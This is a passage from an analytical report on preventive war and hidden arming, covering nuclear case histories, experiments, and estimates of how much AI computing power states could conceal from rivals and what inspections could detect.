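Debs and Monteiro attribute American restraint towards North Korea to the cost of war. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, American commanders told President Bill Clinton during the 1994 crisis to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first ninety days of fighting. These figures exclude civilians, and Seoul lies within range of the North's artillery. By 2002 American intelligence also suspected that North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In the model's terms, C was larger than E, so the target could arm and the deterrer would tolerate it. North Korea tested its first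 bomb in 2006.

The events of 1994 fit this pattern less well. The crisis began when IAEA inspectors found irregularities at North Korean plants and asked for wider powers to investigate. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, quotes William Perry, then Secretary of Defense, as saying later that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". If so, the expected casualties had not deterred them. The Agreed Framework ended the crisis. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors, an exchange close to the payment in Spaniel's model. In 2002 Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium while the deal was in force. Suspicion of a hidden investment helped to destroy the agreement, but it did not lead to war.

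The heavy losses expected in a war also protected the Soviet Union. American intelligence knew that Stalin wanted a bomb but misjudged his progress. In the summer of 1949 it thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. In Bas and Coe's theory, a deterrer that waits for a programme to mature can be surprised in this way. A better estimate might not have changed American policy, though, since an attack would have meant another world war. Fuhrmann notes that some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons.

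President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, but the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In the 1980s the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved plans to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called off the raid at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and Pakistani officials were considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites.

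The deterrer did not seriously doubt that a nuclear programme existed in any of these cases. The cases support Debs and Monteiro's claim that a target is free to arm if war would be sufficiently costly, but they provide no evidence for the more surprising claim that a rational government may attack a country that has nothing to hide.

### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful purposes and the IAEA was inspecting. Everyone could see the building, so the dispute was about what Iraq meant to do with it. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the strike Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and Israel would have been lost. Better satellites would not have resolved that dispute. Reliable inspectors might have, but only if Israel had trusted them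 to catch a later diversion of material. Debs and Monteiro attribute the same doubt about the future to Washington in 2003.

Syria really did take a hidden action, building an undeclared reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel discovered the reactor and bombed it in September 2007, before it began operating. In the model, this is the branch in which the deterrer receives clear evidence and attacks. Such failed gambles on secrecy should happen occasionally when detection is good but not good enough to deter.

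Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the reactor. President Bush wrote in his memoir that the Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would have produced "severe blowback". American intelligence officials said in 2008 that they had been highly confident the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. The two governments had broadly the same evidence but made different decisions, which suggests that the feared loss mattered as much as the chance that Syria was arming. Algeria may also have wanted a bomb, but it had not fought a major war with Israel, and Israel did not attack its nuclear plants.

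Air strikes are unlikely to provide examples of mistaken preventive wars, because a government can bomb only what it has located. During the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi nuclear facilities escaped damage because the United States did not know where they were, or that they existed. A deterrer acting on suspicion alone needs a larger operation, such as an invasion that lets it search the whole country or replace the government. This is one reason Iraq in 2003 has no close parallel in the table.

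The Allied campaign against a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway between 1942 and 1944 is a closer parallel in one respect. The Allies believed the plant was the main bottleneck in a German bomb programme, and discovered near the end of the war that Germany had not come close to a bomb. But they were already fighting Germany, so the false suspicion affected their choice of targets and did not help start the war.

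### Iran and the last steps to a bomb

Outsiders knew a great deal about Iran's nuclear programme before Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. Two weeks earlier the IAEA had reported that Iran held 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The agency had no credible sign of a current, undeclared weapons programme, but Iran had not explained nuclear material from past secret work, so the agency could not confirm that the programme was entirely peaceful. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on the day of the attack that Iran had recently taken new steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons.

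So the dispute was mostly about intentions, though a possible hidden action was central to it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains why that action is hard to rule out. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium requires large plants or releases traces that inspectors can detect, but a small laboratory may be enough for the final work on a weapon, so monitoring has concentrated on the material. A government can exploit this by "hedging", a term from the political scientist Vipin Narang. It builds up everything it would need under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision to make a bomb.

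Hedging does not fit easily into Debs and Monteiro's model, where the target either invests or does not. Iran's enrichment was a visible investment that increased its power gradually, and for two decades no single step provoked an attack. The model's single detection probability also cannot describe Iran's programme, because the probability was close to 1 for enrichment at declared sites and much lower for weapon design.

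Israel struck nuclear sites, military commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and the inspectors left. The agency estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. By the autumn the agency could no longer verify how much remained or where it was. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026.

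Debs and Monteiro assume in their repeated game that an attack leaves the probability of detection unchanged. The 2025 attacks destroyed equipment but also made it harder to see what Iran did next. A deterrer who can see less has more reason to suspect the target, and may want to attack again sooner than one would expect from the damage alone.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack less likely than press coverage implied. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have had others that nobody had found, and probably had the expertise to rebuild. Iran had also never fought a direct war with Israel, whereas Iraq and Syria had both done so before Israel bombed their reactors. That last condition changed in 2024, when Iran and Israel exchanged missile and air attacks. Israel also damaged Iranian air defences and badly weakened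 Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. By 2025 an attack had become easier and less risky, and Iran more threatening, so the attack that year is not strong evidence that doubts about a hidden programme had grown.

Secret nuclear work may become harder to detect. Allison and Herzog expect the technologies that help a state build a bomb unnoticed, including AI and 3D printing, to improve quickly because they are in commercial demand. Detection has tended to improve in jumps after a scandal, as it did when inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991. In Allison and Herzog's simulations, detection starts with a score of 50 and concealment with 20. These scores are assumptions, chosen to reflect a consensus that detection is now ahead, so the simulations can illustrate how the gap might close but not predict when.

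### Counting changes in power

Debs and Monteiro support their focus on military investment by counting how often, from 1816 to 2007, relative power between major powers shifted by more than 10 per cent in a single year. They found 5 such shifts on an economic index and 111 on a military one. This is good evidence that economic growth rarely changes the balance of power fast enough to cause a preventive war on its own.

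The one-year limit favours that conclusion, because economic changes accumulate. A country that gains 2 per cent a year on its rival never appears in the count, although it gains more than 20 per cent in ten years. Some of the 111 military shifts may be effects of wars, because countries mobilise when war begins and demobilise when it ends.

Neither figure measures hidden arming. Historians can measure an army's size or budget without knowing what its rivals saw at the time, so an open rearmament programme counts the same as a secret one. The count also leaves out investments that a government considered but abandoned for fear of attack. If Debs and Monteiro are right about deterrence, those are the cases in which threats work best. A first nuclear weapon could also transform a country's position while barely changing its number of soldiers or its military budget.

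### What the statistics on nuclear attacks can show

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. It counts only official uses of force meant to delay the development of a bomb as attacks. It counts a state as having seriously considered an attack if, for example, its leader authorised a strike that never took place, it asked another country for help, or a leader or cabinet-level official argued privately for a strike.

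They then tested statistically which circumstances made these events more likely and found three: earlier violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and divergent foreign policy interests. The estimated coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Such a large coefficient would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the strength of the effect is very uncertain. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 from the original data and code. This rules out a calculation error but does not test whether the result holds under other reasonable methods.

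The three circumstances all plausibly affect how much a government fears a rival's bomb, so the results support the importance of E but not of C. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about condemnation discouraged attacks. This fits poorly with the case histories, including Fuhrmann's own account, in which the likely military consequences helped to restrain the United States from attacking China and North Korea, and fear of condemnation helped to restrain India. This may be partly because the study counts plans as well as attacks, and the danger of retaliation might stop a raid without stopping ministers from arguing for one.

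Attacks are also rare, and a few long rivalries account for most of them. Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote in 2012 that only two peacetime strikes had occurred since 1941, on Osiraq and al-Kibar. That count omits the American missile attack on an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993 and the bombing of December 1998, both of which Fuhrmann includes in his survey. With so few events, how two or three are classified can matter a great deal.

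In a cross-national analysis on the Rising Powers Initiative's blog, a state's risk of being attacked rises as it approaches a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for states that never sought one. The rise fits Bas and Coe's theory, in which deterrers wait before attacking. But advanced programmes are also easier to find than new ones, so the same rise could appear even if governments attacked every programme as soon as they noticed it.

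The hidden-arming account depends on what the deterrer could detect, which none of Fuhrmann and Kreps's three circumstances measures. Their sample also ends before the invasion of Iraq. A direct test would require a list of countries that others *suspected* of arming, including those that turned out to be innocent, and an estimate of how likely others were to notice a secret programme. The innocent countries that nobody attacked would be the hardest to find, because suspicions that were neither confirmed nor acted on leave few records.

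### Power shifts in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter sets the costs and the odds. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley had pairs of students divide a prize worth 1 in each round. Player A proposed a division, and player B accepted or rejected it. Rejection cost each player 0.2 and started a lottery for the prize in that round and all later ones. Both players knew that B had a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round but only 30 per cent from the second round on.

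After each round the computer ended the game or let it continue. In one version the chance of continuing was 70 per cent, which gives an average of 3.3 rounds. B could expect 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13 from fighting at once. Peace was worth only about 1.56 to B, even if A gave B the entire first prize, because A would offer so little later. When the chance of continuing was 30 per cent, fighting was worth 0.8, and A could match that by offering about 0.73. In theory, B should therefore always fight when the chance of continuing is 70 per cent and never when it is 30 per cent.

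Thirty-six students played each version. In the second half of the experiment, when they had some experience, they rejected 63 per cent of first-round offers in the long game and 51 per cent in the short one. That difference is weak evidence (p = 0.08, one-sided). The difference was clearer among offers of at least half the prize, where the rates were 61 and 45 per cent. The prospect of a longer future made fighting more common, as the theory predicts, but the players fought about half the time even in the short game, where they had no strategic reason to.

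In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found much the same with a different design. A rising player and a declining player divided 10 tokens in each of two stages, and the declining player could fight in either stage for all 20. Fighting cost each side 5 tokens. In the main version, the declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second. An immediate fight was worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens, more than the 10 the rising player could offer in the first stage. When the first-stage chance was 70 per cent, the fight was worth 9 tokens, so the rising player could offer enough.

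| Version | Prediction for the first stage | Declining players who fought |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent falling to 30 | War | 56.6% |
| 70 per cent falling to 30 | Peace | 41.0% |
| 80 per cent falling to 30, with a binding promise about the second stage | Peace | 44.3% |

The binding promise is the most direct test of the commitment problem, and it reduced fighting by 12 percentage points. Non-binding promises had no detectable effect. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens at once, declining players still fought 46.8 per cent of the time in the first version and 25.1 per cent in the second. These fights may reflect resentment of unequal offers, or distrust. The peaceful choices in the first version do not refute the theory, because a player who dislikes risk may reasonably prefer a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average. In further versions, free communication and repeated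 play with the same partner made fighting less common.

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, compared the commitment problem with private information as causes of conflict. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, but when power was about to shift, private information made no significant difference. This result may not count against Debs and Monteiro's argument that a lack of information causes wars. In the rationalist theory Quek tested, private information concerns hidden type, while their argument concerns hidden action, which might have a different effect.

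Neither Tingley's game nor the one in *Preventive Wars* can settle that, because the players don't choose whether to arm. Power shifts automatically, by an amount both players know.

### When players cannot see each other's weapons

An earlier experiment did hide the investment. In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), two players earned money over 12 rounds and could each buy one "rocket" per round for one Australian dollar. Either could also pay $1.50 to strike the other. A strike by the player with more rockets wiped out the victim's past earnings and 90 per cent of their future ones. A strike by the player with fewer rockets destroyed only the attacker, and if both had the same number, a strike destroyed both. The experimenters used neutral words such as "token" and "deactivate" with the players.

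One player struck in 13 of the 29 pairs who could see each other's rockets, but in only 3 of the 29 pairs who could not, and one of those 3 players later described the strike as a mistake. The players bought about as many rockets in both versions, at an average cost of $7.22 when rockets were visible and $7.60 when they were hidden. One player got ahead at some point in 17 of the visible pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. One player also got ahead in 16 of the hidden pairs, but none of the players who were ahead knew it, and none of them struck.

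Secrecy therefore made attacks much less common, which seems to contradict Debs and Monteiro, but the attacker faces different risks in the two cases. Their deterrer knows that it can destroy the unfinished programme today and fears only the consequences of waiting. In the rocket game, a purchase takes effect in the next round, so there is hardly any time when the rival has bought a weapon but cannot yet use it. A player who attacks without knowing what the rival has may be destroyed instead. This is closer to Baliga and Sjöström's "deterrence by doubt".

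The preventive motive did appear when weapons were visible and unequal. In a third version, one player began half a rocket ahead, and 21 of 30 pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the stronger players struck in the first round, before the other side could catch up. They gained no money by striking, since a player who cared only about earnings would never buy a rocket or strike. When the experimenters let such unequal pairs trade, only 7 of 26 ended in a strike.

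An older experiment comes close to the missing design. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, let players request an inspection of the other side's weapons, refuse such a request, or launch a surprise attack. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, plan an experiment that adds economic ties and sanctions to a game between a rising and a declining power, but its main questions do not concern secrecy.

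An experiment to test Debs and Monteiro's mechanism would have to let one player secretly buy future strength and give the other an imperfect signal of this before the strength arrived. The experimenter could then raise the probability of detection from 50 to 90 per cent, with everything else fixed. With the payoffs in the earlier two-period example, the model predicts that the share of pairs who fight would fall from 83 per cent to zero. Players in the other games responded to incentives much less sharply than theory predicts, so the actual fall may well be smaller. The rate at which players attack opponents who have bought nothing would be more informative than the size of the fall.

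## Estimates of how much AI computing power can be hidden

Outsiders have to estimate the probability that a real AI project will be detected, whereas the experimenter sets it in a laboratory game. Most published estimates are narrower, and concern how many AI chips a government or company could acquire and run without its rivals knowing.

A rival might find a data centre without learning what its chips are computing. Missing one might not matter if it is too small to change the balance of power.

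### What a data centre gives away

AI projects depend on very few chip suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips. Three companies make the special memory these chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments could enforce limits on AI, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. A covert project therefore has to divert chips from known factories, which keep records of orders and shipments.

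The chips also need a lot of electricity. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100 chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need up to about 130 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Almost all of that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment needed to remove it is often visible from above. Builders, suppliers and technicians also know about the site and may reveal it.

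The table shows how these signs get weaker as a site gets smaller. Size is given in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one H100 chip. The electrical power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's rounded value of one kilowatt per chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Yes |
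| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually, by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much less often |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Not from its appearance |

A site with 10,000 chips stands out because it needs a lot of cooling for a building of its size, about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

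The evidence for a dividing line at 10 megawatts is thin. It comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Small sites are also hard to find because there are so many candidates. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records don't narrow the search much, because other businesses use as much power. A steady demand of 10 megawatts could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and a demand of 0.1 megawatts could come from any of millions of businesses in the United States alone.

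How much computing power a state can hide depends heavily on what access investigators have. Satellites can photograph a site without permission, but a hostile government can close its airspace to aircraft. Investigators need the utility's help to read its electricity records, which don't show sites that generate their own power. Seismic sensors can help confirm that an underground site is running, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they can't be used to search a whole country. A state that suspects a rival would usually have only satellites, spies and intercepted communications.

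The table applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If the operator is trying to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

An operator could also split a project among many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that new training methods need less communication between chips, which makes it easier to spread a training run over distant locations. A project with 100,000 chips could then use a hundred sites, each with the power demand of a large hotel. But every extra site adds staff and suppliers who might expose it. If each site had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposure, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the hundred was exposed, though finding one would not reveal how many others there were.

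### Chips smuggled to China

Smuggling provides the best evidence of how many chips escape notice in practice. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Since then, Chinese buyers of the best chips have had a reason to hide their purchases, even for civilian uses such as running a chatbot. A hidden purchase is therefore weak evidence of a secret military project. Export controls can limit a rival's computing power while making it harder to measure, because Nvidia knows less about chips that pass through front companies than about chips it sells openly.

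In April 2025 the United States also began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the next three months. The controls may tighten again. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang might hang on as CEO*, expected that a spy scandal surrounding Nvidia's chief executive would help those who want stricter rules.

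In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, and is comparable to what the American company xAI had at the time. If the true figure is at the top of the range, China obtained more computing power from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

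Epoch AI, a research group, reached this figure by two methods. One tracks chips as they leave legitimate sellers. The group added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total smuggled would be 800,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 2 million at 10 per cent, and 250,000 at 80 per cent.

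Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of equipment to a front company that passed it on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, although other passages suggest that prosecutors believe at least half of all the chips arrived there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other roughly 50,000 did not necessarily go to China, and Epoch AI's calculation includes the possibility that none did.

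The other method estimates sales inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal and dealers need to attract customers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of dealers by a plausible number of chips per dealer, then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. The weak point is the number of chips per dealer, for which Epoch AI mostly used a range of 204 to 12,000 a year, so a few very large dealers could change the total considerably.

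The first calculation gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because both rely on investigative journalism and probably count some of the same chips. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, which narrows the final range. The narrower range would be fully justified only if the errors in the two calculations were unrelated.

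*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, an earlier paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is similar, at 169,000, but these two estimates are not independent either, because Epoch AI based its calculation of sales inside China on CNAS's.

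Smuggled chips are not necessarily part of a secret project. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, which suggests many separate buyers. The Chinese government may know where many of the chips are, even if the American government does not. Epoch AI's estimate also excludes chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent over the internet, which American rules generally allow. Chinese companies can therefore use more computing power than the chips in China provide.

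The 25 per cent also cannot be used as p, the detection probability in Debs and Monteiro's model. Epoch AI expects smuggling to be easier to detect than to stop, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier shipments. In Debs and Monteiro's model, however, detection deters arming only if it comes before the new capability is ready. If prosecutors discover a shipment two years after it happens, the chips may already have been used to train the AI model that the deterrer feared.

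### Chips with no known owner

Another approach starts with all the chips that factories have produced and subtracts those that researchers can trace. Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A public database links 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

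The limit of a million chips is uncertain because it rests on a judgement about how many of the remaining chips researchers could trace. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Researchers have used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate data centres that hold only 15 per cent of the world's chips, although that search covered only large sites. A government could order a company to move some of its chips to a secret site, and the ownership records would stay the same. The largest hidden cluster could then exceed a million chips even if every chip had a known owner.

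The calculation requires no agreement between governments. Neither do the smuggling estimates or the use of satellites.

### What inspectors could add

An agreement could give each side access to the other's records and buildings. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, describes such an agreement in a scenario called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), and they delay its arrival until 2040. The project presents Plan A mainly as a recommendation, not a prediction.

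Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the agreement would account for chips. The two governments would tell chip companies to supply only licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to check. They would trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Alexander reports that the project expects the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way.

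Inspectors at a licensed data centre could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the declared results. If they were still in doubt, they could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went straight from the factory to a monitored site, the search for hidden chips would have to succeed only once, when the agreement began. Without such controls, a covert project could keep growing.

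Even then, inspectors might misjudge what the declared chips were doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing how companies divide their computing power between research and other uses. They think strong safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. If the same error applied to nearly all the world's chips, the misjudged computing power would be far greater than that of a hidden site with 1 per cent of them.

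The AI Futures Project also estimated how much computing power China could hide before the agreement took effect. Its central estimate is roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's total, according to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* (2026), written by one of the scenario's co-authors. Online comments on the scenario quote an 80 per cent range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent from the project's detailed analysis. Alexander's figure of 98.5 per cent therefore leaves about as much computing power hidden as the top of that range. The co-author thinks the United States could hide a similar share but says that the team has studied this less closely.

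The range applies to a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the agreement and leaves the United States without unambiguous evidence of cheating. It also depends on the American government carrying out the plan's policies competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the central estimate of hidden computing power would be 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 200,000 to 2.8 million.

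These shares are much smaller than the 3 per cent of world computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The two estimates are compatible because many smuggled chips would no longer be hidden once both governments and the chip companies searched for them together. A dealer who can evade American customs officers may not be able to evade Chinese officials who want the agreement to succeed. Hidden chips would be harder to find if a government were itself cheating, since it could falsify its own records. China may also hold the best records of where Chinese-made chips went, since Huawei designs them and SMIC makes them.

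Outsiders have questioned whether the inspections could work in time. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own account, many essential systems do not exist yet and core work is late or has not begun. Plan A would nevertheless go from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Friedman adds that each side would still have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Fear of such spying may have given Saddam Hussein a reason to exclude inspectors.

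In *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, Larsen (2026) writes that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain. The 0.5 per cent estimate is best read as a judgement about a well-run agreement, not a measurement of what China could hide today.

The estimate covers only what a government could divert without being caught at the time, and leaves out the chance of later discovery. In the scenario, reliable lie detectors and better verification methods make both sides very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Members of the team think someone would very probably discover a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents even without such advances, but they are less sure of this.

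### How large a hidden project would have to be

Whether a hidden cluster could shift the balance of power depends partly on what its owner wants to use it for. Some dangerous capabilities may require a fixed amount of computing power, regardless of how much others have. In a race, the hidden project's advantage depends on how much computing power it has compared with its rivals.

Proposals for international agreements give an idea of the fixed amounts. Those that Koopmanschap and Barten list would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, the approximate time to reach each limit would be:

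| Hidden cluster in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 1 month |

If 10²⁴ operations could produce something dangerous, a site that satellites can barely detect would be large enough. If the threshold were 10²⁷, a project would need a cluster closer to the largest that anyone thinks a government could hide. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability, so a cluster that is harmless today may become dangerous later.

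A hidden project would be at a severe disadvantage in a race. Larsen reports the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in research computing makes the rapid improvement of AI by AI about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of its rival's computing power would take 36 years to make the progress its rival made in one, with a range of about 12 to 64 years. Nobody has tested the ratio over such a large difference.

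Alexander similarly reports that a covert project with 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is slow compared with an unrestrained race, but Plan A would deliberately hold back the declared projects for about as long. The full research openness that Plan A recommends would make declared projects easier to inspect, but it would also help a covert one keep up. The co-author estimates that covert projects could use about 38 per cent of everyone else's progress under full openness, compared with 7 per cent under strict secrecy.

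The co-author estimates an overall risk of about 20 per cent, over the first ten years, that a covert project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force the others to respond. This is high for a project with so few chips, especially since the co-author also thinks neither government may be likely to attempt one. If the chance of an attempt were 40 per cent, half of all attempts would have to get that far to produce this risk. The estimate is a personal judgement and does not follow from the share of chips alone.

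A fixed limit on hidden computing power also becomes harder to enforce as the total number of chips grows. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, inspectors can rule out a hidden cluster of one million by accounting for 99.5 per cent of the total. If it has 2 billion, they have to account for 99.95 per cent. But the same hidden million would then be a tenth as large relative to the declared projects, so a hidden competitor would be further behind.

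In Debs and Monteiro's terms, a hidden cluster too small to matter adds little to E, the gain from arming, so failing to find it would not be a reason for war. Slow progress also gives others more time to discover the project. If they had a 20 per cent chance of finding it each year, they would have an 89 per cent chance of finding it within ten years, slightly more than the 87.5 per cent that was enough for peace in the earlier numerical example. At the same rate, it would take about 21 years to reach the 99 per cent needed for a capability worth a hundred times its cost.

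## What outsiders can see of training runs and AI-driven research

Even a rival that had found every AI chip in the world would not know what the chips were computing. An AI company uses the same hardware to answer customers' questions, test research ideas and train its next model, which look much alike from outside the building. The reactor at Osiraq was also in plain view in 1981, and the dispute was about its purpose. But an AI developer can change what its chips are doing without rebuilding anything.

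### Secret work in a known building

Developers train a leading model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Much of that practice consists of generating answers, which chips also do when serving paying customers.

Research is even harder to see. A better algorithm lets a developer get more capability from the same chips, and finding one may take very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers made about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The corresponding limit on total computation was about 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could complete in about four days. Scher knows of no method that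 could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at large scale. Developers therefore need far more chips to confirm an idea than to come up with it.

A developer that hides work inside its known data centres also avoids the chip shortage that would slow a secret site. As with Iran's nuclear programme, no single probability of detection applies, because rivals may be almost certain to notice the data centre but very unlikely to notice the research inside it.

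### When a small lead could become a large one

Hidden research would matter more if AI systems could do much of it themselves. Suppose one developer is three months behind another, and progress becomes ten times faster once a developer's models reach a certain level. In the three months before its rival reaches that level, the leader makes progress that would have taken thirty months at the old pace. If progress does not speed up, the lead stays at three months.

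Making researchers faster does not speed up progress by the same amount. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for AI capabilities to advance twice as fast. Capabilities depend on training computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. If each had contributed half of past progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

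Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling that rate with the same chips would take nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the necessary speed-up grows over time. Cotra estimates it at perhaps ten times today, with wide uncertainty.

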